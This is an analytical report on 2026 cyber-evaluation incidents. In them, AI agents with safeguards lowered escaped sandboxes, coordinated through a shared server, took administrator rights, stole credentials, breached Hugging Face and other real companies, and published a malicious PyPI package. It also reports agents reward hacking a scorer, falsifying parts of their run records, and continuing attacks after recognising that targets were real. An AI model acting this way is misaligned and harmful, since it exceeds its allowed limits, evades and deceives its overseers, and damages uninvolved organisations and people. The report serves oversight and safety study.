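# Failures of supervision and containment when AI agents are tested on hacking with safeguards lowered

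## How AI models are tested on hacking, and why safeguards are switched off

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these evaluations on new models before release, as do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the security firm Irregular. They usually test an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line, so that it can act as well as answer. The testers give the agent a hacking task, often with some of the model's usual safeguards switched off. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems.

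In 2026 several of these tests reached real organisations. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some people blame supervision, saying that those responsible for the test did not set, check, watch or enforce its limits. Others blame training, saying that it left the model inclined to cross limits it should have respected. Another question is whether anyone should have run the tests under those conditions at all. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how such a test works.

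### One run, from instruction to score

Most cyber evaluations are built around capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises in which the goal is to retrieve a secret string (the "flag") from a target machine. Human hacking competitions use the same format. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the model is given a fictional scenario, told that a flag is on another machine on the network, and left to work out how to break in and retrieve it.

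*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark in OpenAI's July tests, is narrower and harder. Its 898 tasks are built from known flaws in real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets an input that triggers the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It must turn that input into a working attack, which here means running code with privileges the system should deny it.

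At the start of a run, the harness (the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and limits) gives the agent a workspace and access to a separate target. The agent receives a short prompt, the program's source code, a description of the flaw and the input that triggers it. By default the testers hold back the patch, because it would reveal the root cause. The model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, and issues a command. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to decide what to try next. The agent can attack the target many times and ask for a clean copy if it breaks the old one. If an attack works, the agent can read the flag, which no legitimate interface exposes, and submit it. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, averaged about 50 minutes and 257 model calls on the tasks it solved.

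Under the published scoring, a run counts as a success only if the agent submits the right flag and a second AI agent, after reading the whole record of the run, judges that the attack used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, of which 120 counted as successes, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. Often the agent had found a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one, and switched to it. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of skill. It is, but it also resembles reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's own version of the scoring left out the second check, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so in the July tests any route to the flag would have scored.

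An ExploitGym score measures roughly how often an agent can turn a known flaw into control of a program, given one attempt, two hours, and a target with the standard defences of modern systems turned off. With those defences back on, Mythos Preview kept 45 of its 157 successes and GPT-5.5 kept 21 of its 120. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent could break into a real company, though these results are not reassuring.

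Some of the tasks may be impossible, because not every flaw can be exploited and Wang and colleagues did not have a proven attack for every one of their 898 tasks. OpenAI later counted 198 that none of its models had ever solved, though some of those may be solvable. An agent given an impossible task can score only by doing something other than the task.

### Why testers lower the safeguards

A model that declines a task scores zero on it, even if it could have solved it. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetted-access programmes, which remove the filters around a model for approved security research, but GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks on safety grounds. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks without OpenAI's default filters and none with them. The filters stopped the agent before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond exploring its environment.

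The figure of 120 matters because vetted-access programmes give some users the unfiltered model, and because the protections on the filtered one can fail. OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, the safety documentation for a model of September 2024, reported that o1-preview resisted automated attempts to talk it out of a refusal only 44% of the time. That figure is for an old model, and later safeguards may well do better, but a developer that measured only the guarded model would be relying on those safeguards to hold.

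The more formal reason for switching safeguards off is that release rules depend on what a model can do without them. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An underestimate would put a model in too low a class, and the safeguards it needs would never be built. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking as one reason for strengthening monitoring and containment throughout training.

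Developers deciding whether to release a model need an upper limit on its hacking ability, but a test can show only what the model managed during that test. OpenAI's framework acknowledges this and treats any one-time measurement as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that an upper bound is the whole point of testing. Switching off refusals and filters removes one cause of underestimates, but testers can still underestimate a model by giving it too little time, too few attempts, clumsy instructions or too few tools. Testers who want to find the upper limit therefore always have a reason to give the agent more time, tools and help.

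### Four protections, and which ones were missing

The phrase "lowered safeguards" runs together protections that work in quite different ways.

Refusal is a model's trained tendency to decline requests to attack something. A cyber classifier is a separate model that detects and blocks dangerous hacking requests or outputs, whether or not the main model would comply. Monitoring means watching an agent's actions, reasoning or network traffic so that someone can intervene. Containment means technical limits on what the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. A developer can remove any of these safeguards and keep the rest, and OpenAI and Anthropic removed different ones.

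| Protection | OpenAI's July 2026 tests | Anthropic's tests that reached real organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal learned in training | Reduced | Kept |
| Classifiers that block | Off | Off |
| Monitoring | No chain-of-thought monitoring; network security alerts on | Usual misuse monitoring off |
| Containment | Sandbox with no direct internet access, but with a route for installing software | Sandbox that Anthropic wrongly believed had no internet access |

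OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", which leaves open how much reluctance remained. The company had also left out other production safeguards, which are the classifiers, instructions and reviews that surround a model when customers use it. The missing safeguards included the standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds and the "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead. OpenAI already used software to read the chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. Ordinary network security alerts covered the research environment, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident records one from 27 June that responders traced to an ExploitGym run.

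Anthropic's models had their normal safety training, which the company stresses because it sometimes tests "helpful-only" models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 defines these as versions with safeguards and other harmlessness training removed. Turning off a classifier, which is an outside check, is a much smaller step because the model keeps the training that may make it refuse an instruction. The Anthropic models that attacked real organisations could in principle have refused, so their behaviour is more informative about training than a helpful-only model's would have been.

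The case for lowering safeguards does not apply equally to all four protections. Refusals and blocking classifiers lower the score, so testers who want to measure a model's full capability have to disable them or work around them. A monitor that only watches does not affect the score unless someone acts on an alert or the model changes its behaviour because it suspects it is being watched. The aim of measuring full capability therefore does not explain why nobody was reading the chains of thought. The testers may have thought of monitoring as protection against malicious customers, which a laboratory test does not need.

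The case for containment is more mixed, because a tightly sealed agent lacks tools that a human attacker would have. UK AISI accepted weaker containment for this reason in a July test of models from OpenAI and another developer. According to OpenAI's statement of 4 August on outside testing (OpenAI, 2026), the institute disabled the classifiers and deliberately gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. It relied partly on a written scope, which defines the systems and actions that a test permits. The prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits.

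### What longer runs add

Testers used to be able to count on agents giving up or going in circles fairly early. They no longer can with long-horizon models, which developers train to work on one task for hours or days without human direction. Wang and colleagues gave two Anthropic models up to six hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first 30 minutes and few more after that. Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks well after two hours, with no clear levelling off. A two-hour limit would understate what Mythos Preview can do, and the obvious remedy is to allow more time.

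In its July tests, OpenAI set different limits on how much its agents could reason, some far higher than in any of its products. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents in the tens of thousands, each of which was supposed to work alone.

An agent can put extra effort into solving the task or into getting around it. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox. This makes sense for unsolved tasks, because after several hours the agent has run out of legitimate ideas but still has instructions to get the flag.

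Large numbers of runs matter separately from long hours, because they bring out rare behaviour. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have got onto the internet and found six involved in break-ins at real organisations, or about one in 23,500. A few dozen trial runs would almost certainly miss something this rare. At that rate, a batch of 20,000 independent runs would have a 57% chance of containing at least one such run (1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^20,000). This figure is only an illustration, because four of the six runs came from a single flawed scenario and other environments would have different rates. Still, a trial without incidents is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure when the real test has a thousand times as many runs.

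### The assumption about fictional targets

This practice rests on an assumption that seemed safe for years. The reasoning was that even an agent that succeeded completely would harm nobody, because the company and its data were invented and the machines existed only for the exercise. Anthropic has since revised its view, but it acknowledges that a range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

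Using a fictional target doesn't protect real systems if the agent can reach them, either by breaking out of the sandbox or because the sandbox was never fully closed. Safety therefore depends on containment, and more so as testers remove refusals, classifiers and monitors. Anthropic acknowledges this, writing that running without the usual safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". But a sandbox is itself a computer system whose software has flaws, and these tests measure how well the agent can exploit software flaws.

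OpenAI had seen a small version of the problem in September 2024. The o1 system card describes a capture-the-flag test of a version of o1-preview that lacked the release model's additional safety training. A bug kept the target machine from starting, so the task could not be solved as designed. When the model could not connect, it explored the network to find out why and came across an administrative interface that a misconfiguration had left open. It briefly tried to repair the target, then used the interface to start a new copy in a way that revealed the flag.

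OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, which seems fair because the model tried to fix the target first. The company also saw in it elements of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as access and resources. One run is little evidence of how common this behaviour was. The model was a weak hacker that solved roughly 7% of professional-level challenges, with twelve attempts at each, and OpenAI rated its cyber risk as low. It still got round the test, because the broken task led it to look for another route and a configuration mistake left one open.

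No harm followed. OpenAI explained that its infrastructure did not rely on the boundary the model had crossed for security, and the model had no reason to go further once it had its flag. The agents of July 2026 were far better at hacking and had much more time, and many of those working on impossible tasks believed that a flag alone would not be enough to pass the scorer.

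## The OpenAI tests that reached Hugging Face

The agents in OpenAI's July tests installed software from a package server, an internal machine that fetches software from public sources and keeps copies. The server ran Artifactory, a commercial product made by JFrog. Many agents used it with the same login, and it did not hide one agent's activity from another. Agents that were supposed to be isolated therefore shared a machine that could reach the internet.

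OpenAI's technical report, published in August, is the main source for what happened before late June. CrowdStrike, a security firm working for OpenAI, helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but the independent investigators who came in later did not examine this period.

### April to June: notes on a shared server

The first file agents are known to have written to the server dates from 20 April. The early cases OpenAI describes came from training runs unrelated to hacking tests. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get online through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file behind.

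Four days later another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own, using the server as a message board. Their ordinary login already let them write files, so they didn't have to break into anything.

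On 13 May an agent with some web access in the same experiment searched Hugging Face for the missing file. It used a Hugging Face user's login token, which was already publicly exposed. Agents were therefore using other people's Hugging Face credentials during ordinary training about two months before the break-in.

By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the package server to reach the internet, partly by using tips from the message board. That same day, agents in another workload found six more exposed Hugging Face tokens, used them to create a repository, and set up a relay for web traffic on Hugging Face's hosting service. This activity closely resembles the July break-in, but OpenAI has found no evidence that the two were connected.

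Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed both an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't describe any action in response. In early July, about six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or understand what the communication meant. This looks like the most consequential of the missed signals, because the team had seen both things the July attack would depend on while there was still plenty of time to act.

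### The June takeover and the July restart

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a previously unknown flaw in the package server that gave their ordinary login administrator rights. They created administrator accounts for themselves, and by 29 June they were running their own commands on the server.

The security alert of 27 June concerned a systematic search inside the research network for services that accept connections (a port sweep). The responders who traced it to the ExploitGym run also saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

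By then the agents had held administrator rights for only about a day, and the responders seem to have missed that they had them, since OpenAI mentions finding the evidence only on 5 July. The alert may also have looked harmless because a port sweep is unsurprising during a hacking test. But the agents were supposed to be working alone, and the responders knew they were not.

The run continued for another week, until the agents sent so much traffic to the package server that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorised account and other changes that amounted to an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then started a new server, withdrew the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flaw and restricted the requests agents could make.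 It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed that day.

This response was much firmer than the one in June, but it consisted mostly of repairs. The agents had just taken over part of the company's infrastructure during a test, yet hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, two days after the discovery. OpenAI describes no inquiry before the restart into why the agents had done this or whether the next batch would do the same. The rebuilt server still fetched material from the internet on the agents' behalf. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what they knew about the message board. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

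### Into Hugging Face

The first of the July runs that outsiders later studied began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. The repaired server kept these tests offline for roughly three hours, until an agent loaded a public bug-tracking page at 00:06 on 8 July.

The rebuild had wiped the old messages, but agents soon found new ways to leave notes, including in folder names. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, according to METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

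The agents used the board to divide up their work. The agent that started the board passed its research notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents near the end of their budgets agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn about the test. METR thinks the group reached some results that even a very long-running agent would probably not have reached alone.

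On 9 July agents broke into a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. The sandbox gave them more flexible internet access than the package server did. Modal's own platform was unaffected. The agents also used a leaked login to store files and stolen credentials in an account at another organisation, which OpenAI does not name. In a 28 July update to its first statement, OpenAI said that agents had entered four accounts during the incident, each on a different outside service, and had only read data in two of them.

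On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, it uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose internal credentials. After another agent repeated this and shared the method, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in.

At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, an agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face production system for the first time. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from control of a single process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

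OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 production workers, the processes that prepare datasets on Hugging Face's servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They copied some private data, including test material from a user's account, and passed parts of it through public repositories. On 13 July an agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's software, but the change never reached production. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets.

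METR counted about 1,200 agents that used the main board between 8 and 13 July, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. METR used an AI model to identify the participants and counted supporting work, such as searching for exposed credentials, as taking part, so not all of the 700 got inside Hugging Face.

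Hugging Face measured the attack differently, by counting the attacker actions it could recover from logs. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the company's technical timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. It starts two days before the break-in because Hugging Face included logs from a sandbox that the agents had used to prepare the attack.

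At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone. METR thinks an outside process probably ended the runs, but could not identify it. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this was almost certainly not a deliberate response to it. The remaining agents were much less active, but they copied Hugging Face's source code during this period. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and got Modal to close off the rented sandbox.

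### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it said that an autonomous agent system was responsible. It did not know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI reports no alert of its own from the restart on 7 July until 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. The activity came from a separate set of attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Agents had regained administrator rights over the rebuilt server on 13 July and left key material behind. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found that material and used it to get back in.

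At 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI credential store, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. At 17:34, an agent captured a flag by solving its hacking task in the intended way. Responders began to shut down the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

On 20 July, responders linked the incident to Hugging Face when they found its credentials among the files that agents had stored in the outside account. They contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own intruder. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI told Hugging Face what it had concluded and blocked ExploitGym from running at all. During the clean-up, it removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. It made the incident public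 on 21 July.

In its first statement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. That is a fair description of the 19 July alert, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own servers and came six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. Hugging Face found the attack on its systems independently, largely with its own AI tools.

### Two models with unequal roles

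METR estimates that around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single model, which it calls HPIM, after OpenAI's description of it as a highly persistent internal model. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used it, for research. It is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. OpenAI trained HPIM partly for persistence and for working with other agents. HPIM agents carried out the main chain of intrusion, from the first disclosure of credentials to the private code and the internal network.

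GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other 5% or so. In the cases OpenAI describes, its agents mostly used existing openings. One reproduced a working attack on another Hugging Face worker, then tried to get further access but was denied. Another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. A third took a credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset for testing models.

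Neither OpenAI nor METR gives the number of agents that ran on each model, so the 5% figure doesn't show that Sol was much less inclined to join in. If only a small share of the agents ran on Sol, they could make up 5% of the attackers even if they were as likely to join in as the others.

Sol's part in the attack also matters because Sol was already on sale, so the problem was not limited to an experimental model. Sol lacked its usual safeguards in these tests, and some of its agents used stolen access once that access was available. OpenAI first called the other model "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype never meant for the public.

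### What the outside investigators could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the scope and terms. Its comments also led to changes in the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

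The investigators also acknowledge a pressure unrelated to redaction, which is that companies may not invite another investigation if they find one too painful. They admit that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

METR and Redwood Research's agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions addressed which models took part, what their instructions were, what the agents did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI had requested the question about ExploitGym. The agreement did not cover how training produced the behaviour, the quality of the safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans for remediation. METR and Redwood Research therefore cannot determine whether the staff who let the June run continue acted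 reasonably. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and there is little evidence about the alerts and the decisions that followed beyond OpenAI's own account.

Within that scope, the evidence got much better over the three visits. The investigators began with about 80 records of agents' runs, then received about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of intrusion, and they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records chosen by a simple search for contact with the message board. The final collection of about 1,300 records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigation was originally meant to last two days and would have been much weaker if it had stopped then.

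The investigators did not notice until the third visit that agents had falsified small parts of their recorded actions in at least 96 of the records, about 7%. All the cases they found were obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

Many of the records were also far too long to read in full. The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, so one of the models under investigation did much of the analysis. These agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR saw no case of deliberate deception but was not confident it would have caught one. It could not question HPIM because OpenAI had blocked access to the model after the incident.

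These problems weaken the percentages more than the basic account of what happened. Several sources, including Hugging Face's own logs, show that agents communicated, shared stolen credentials and broke into Hugging Face. The estimates of how many agents had a particular reason for doing so depend much more on an AI model's reading of their thoughts.

### What the agents wanted

On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to get the test solutions, describing them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) repeated this explanation the next day. OpenAI kept to it in August, treating the break-in as reward hacking by agents looking for solutions online.

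METR and Redwood Research came to a different conclusion in the report they published the same day. They think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

Their best argument is that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Within an hour of the main board opening, one agent suggested that the secret flags followed a predictable formula, and another later confirmed this by capturing a real flag and checking it against the formula. After that, an agent could work out its flag without attacking its target.

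The agents did not think this would be enough. Under their instructions, they would fail if they used anything other than the assigned flaw. Agents on the board had read about the second check in ExploitGym's published scoring and concluded that it would reject a calculated flag. They also thought an agent that had seen its flag too early might be disqualified, even if it later found a legitimate-looking way to capture it. They were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs that could show how the scorer reached its decisions.

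If METR is right about the motive, hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to get past the second check. OpenAI's tests did not include that check, so an agent could have submitted a calculated flag on 9 July and received full marks.

To test this more systematically, the investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, in the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have more than one reason for joining.

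| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting a target system reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

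When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. They say the two reasons were often hard to tell apart, because the record of another agent's run might contain a solution, evidence about the scorer, or both. Nearly all of the agents were looking for information about the scorer, and most were looking for solutions or records too.

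Some agents had only a vague idea of what they were looking for. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that old logs might contain something new, and that it had plenty of budget left to help the others. The agent coordinating much of the board's work hoped that Hugging Face's machines were connected to the systems hosting the test targets. It seemed to lose interest after others found no sign of this, although its run also ended soon afterwards.

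What the agents took gives some support to OpenAI's version. They downloaded a large private file from CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, and on 8 July they were already asking one another for evaluation material on Hugging Face. The agents that had used Hugging Face in May were also just looking for missing files. OpenAI doesn't ignore the scorer, since its August report describes agents trying to convince the automated evaluator that they had not cheated. The two sides mainly disagree about which aim came first.

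For the agents that joined on 11 July, METR's account fits better. Many of them had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they could get the flags from the board, so stolen answers would have been of little use. Information about the scorer, however, might have helped every agent on the board. The evidence is less clear for the first searches on Hugging Face, which began before most of the group had settled on any plan.

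The difference affects what a developer should change. If the agents wanted answers, keeping solutions out of reach and removing impossible tasks would take away much of their reason to break in. If they wanted to fool the scorer, removing impossible tasks would still help, but hiding the answers would not have stopped them. Adding the missing second check would make the scores more accurate, but it would also create the obstacle that these agents had only imagined.

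## How tests run with outside evaluators reached real organisations

OpenAI built and ran its July tests itself. In the two weeks after its 21 July announcement, it came out that tests built or run by outside evaluators had also reached real companies and people.

Most of these cases involve Irregular, which builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can carry out a hacking campaign across them without help. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm typically runs thousands of simulations on several models before a release, and usually has only about 48 to 72 hours to do so.

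### Four Claude incidents

Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July. Its longer assessment, published in September, added a fourth that its first search had missed. All four happened in exercises that Irregular had built. Each time, Anthropic told the model that it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. The instructions didn't list the systems that the model was allowed to attack or limit where it could look for the flag. In every run, a single agent worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

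Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the simulated application for about 1,800 actions without success, then began searching for anything else that belonged to the company. It found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that company's live web application instead. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding. In three other runs of the same test, the model attacked the same company. In all four runs, it recognised at some point that the system was real but did not stop for that reason.

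In July Anthropic reported stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data, which it called the most serious impact it had found. It did not mention the deletion until September. The agent also found user accounts whose names suggested they were left over from a hacking exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created them, which seems likely because models from other developers were attacking the same address.

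Claude Mythos 5 got online much sooner, about 30 actions into its run, when it found credentials inside the exercise that happened to give it access to the real internet. It also found the fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry where most Python software comes from, and wait for the simulated company to install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but thinks it plausible. If they did, they presumably expected the package to stay inside the simulation.

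The model spent most of the run getting the package published. It needed accounts with outside services, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic said in July that these efforts would probably have made a human participant realise this was no longer an exercise. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing to the real registry would be wrong, but it then convinced itself the registry was simulated. Anthropic largely accepted that explanation in July but no longer does.

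PyPI removed the package within about an hour. By then 15 real systems had installed and run it. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. The run timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

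The figure of 15 systems is therefore less alarming than it may seem, since these machines existed to run suspicious code. But the model had no control over who installed the package, and an ordinary programmer who installed it during that hour would have run the same code without the scanners' precautions. Those precautions also failed for the company whose database the model entered.

An internal research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target halfway through the task when the target machine reached its 24-hour limit and shut down automatically. The model could reach the internet by sending its traffic through machines in the exercise, and it spent a long time testing whether this internet was real. It concluded that this was a sealed replica, then scanned roughly 9,000 targets for another way to the flag.

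The machines near the model's old target belonged to organisations that had nothing to do with the test, but the model assumed they belonged to other contestants. It broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and left a script for controlling a machine remotely. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped attacking it. This is the only one of the four incidents in which the model stopped because the target was real, and Anthropic's later replays suggest that it could easily have carried on.

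The earliest incident, which Anthropic found last, happened in January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by creating a conflict between network addresses. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit with the command provided for this, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times.

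With no way to quit, the model looked for other routes to the target and found a connection to the internet. It then got into an outside organisation's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. It gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the other three because the model tried so hard to stop. But the case makes the supervision look worse, because a working quit command would probably have prevented the incident.

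The Opus 4.6 agent got online by the same path the internal research model found later. A date in the internal model's reasoning suggests that its run took place in June, so the path had been open for about five months. Anthropic says neither company knew about the misconfiguration until late July.

In three of the four incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it lost its target or failed to find the flag there. OpenAI's agents did much the same when they decided their tasks were impossible. In the fourth incident, Mythos 5 went online near the start, when it still had plenty to try inside the exercise. A test that always has a working solution would remove one common reason for leaving the exercise, but it might not have stopped Mythos 5 from doing so.

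### The same environments, other developers

Irregular tests models for several developers, and on 29 July it told OpenAI about a case involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI made this public on 4 August, in the same statement as the UK case. The circumstances were almost identical to those of the Opus 4.7 case. Testers wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and the name of the fictional target matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular has found no effects beyond that site's own data. OpenAI does not say which model was responsible or what made it stop.

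Meta confirmed a similar case the next day, after The Information had reported it. Willison (2026), a software developer who logs what he calls accidental cyberattacks, quotes CNN's account. A Meta spokesperson said that Irregular had misconfigured a test and given Muse Spark, a Meta model, internet access. The model exploited a weakness in another company's system, "in a manner similar to previously-reported instances with other companies".

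Google's case took longer to become public. In May, Google's Gemini model got into protected systems at three companies during tests run by Irregular. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google knew about this in July but confirmed it only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked. Google said it had seen no need to disclose the intrusions, because Gemini had done no harm and had ended each one as soon as it determined that the target was a real company.

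If Google is right, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7 did. Three intrusions that all ended this way would be stronger evidence than the single occasion on which Anthropic's internal model stopped. But the only evidence is Google's own account, and Google had a reason to describe the case as harmless, because that was its justification for not disclosing it sooner. The delay also suggests that the public list of incidents may be incomplete, since companies decide for themselves what is serious enough to announce. Google used a higher threshold than Anthropic did.

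Irregular's own account focuses on the name clash. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in a production database. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name does not belong to a real company or website, but this time the check missed an obscure real domain. The instructions gave the fictional name and the target's addresses inside the simulated network, and in the vast majority of runs the models attacked the simulated target. In a handful of runs they targeted the real domain. In one of those, a model also went to another site with a somewhat similar name and found credentials that someone had posted publicly.

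As Irregular stresses, nobody instructed the models to attack the real domain. Anthropic's models also had no instruction to stay away from it. A human tester who came across a live company website would probably ask before attacking it, but these agents had nobody to ask during the run. They also had false information about what they could reach.

Irregular argues that all the later disclosures concern the same issue as the one of 30 July, and that this issue came from a single evaluation scenario. The first claim is reasonable if the issue is the unintended internet connection. The second is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the July incidents came from three different scenarios and the January one from another challenge. The name clash cannot explain the malicious package, the scan of 9,000 targets or the January break-in, and it may not explain all three companies in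 Google's case. These cases share the environment and its connection to the internet, which is a bigger problem than one badly chosen name.

The firm also thinks the name clash shows nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could break into it. This is a good argument about capabilities but not about behaviour, because how easily a model could break in has no bearing on whether it should have tried, or on whether it stopped once it knew the company was real.

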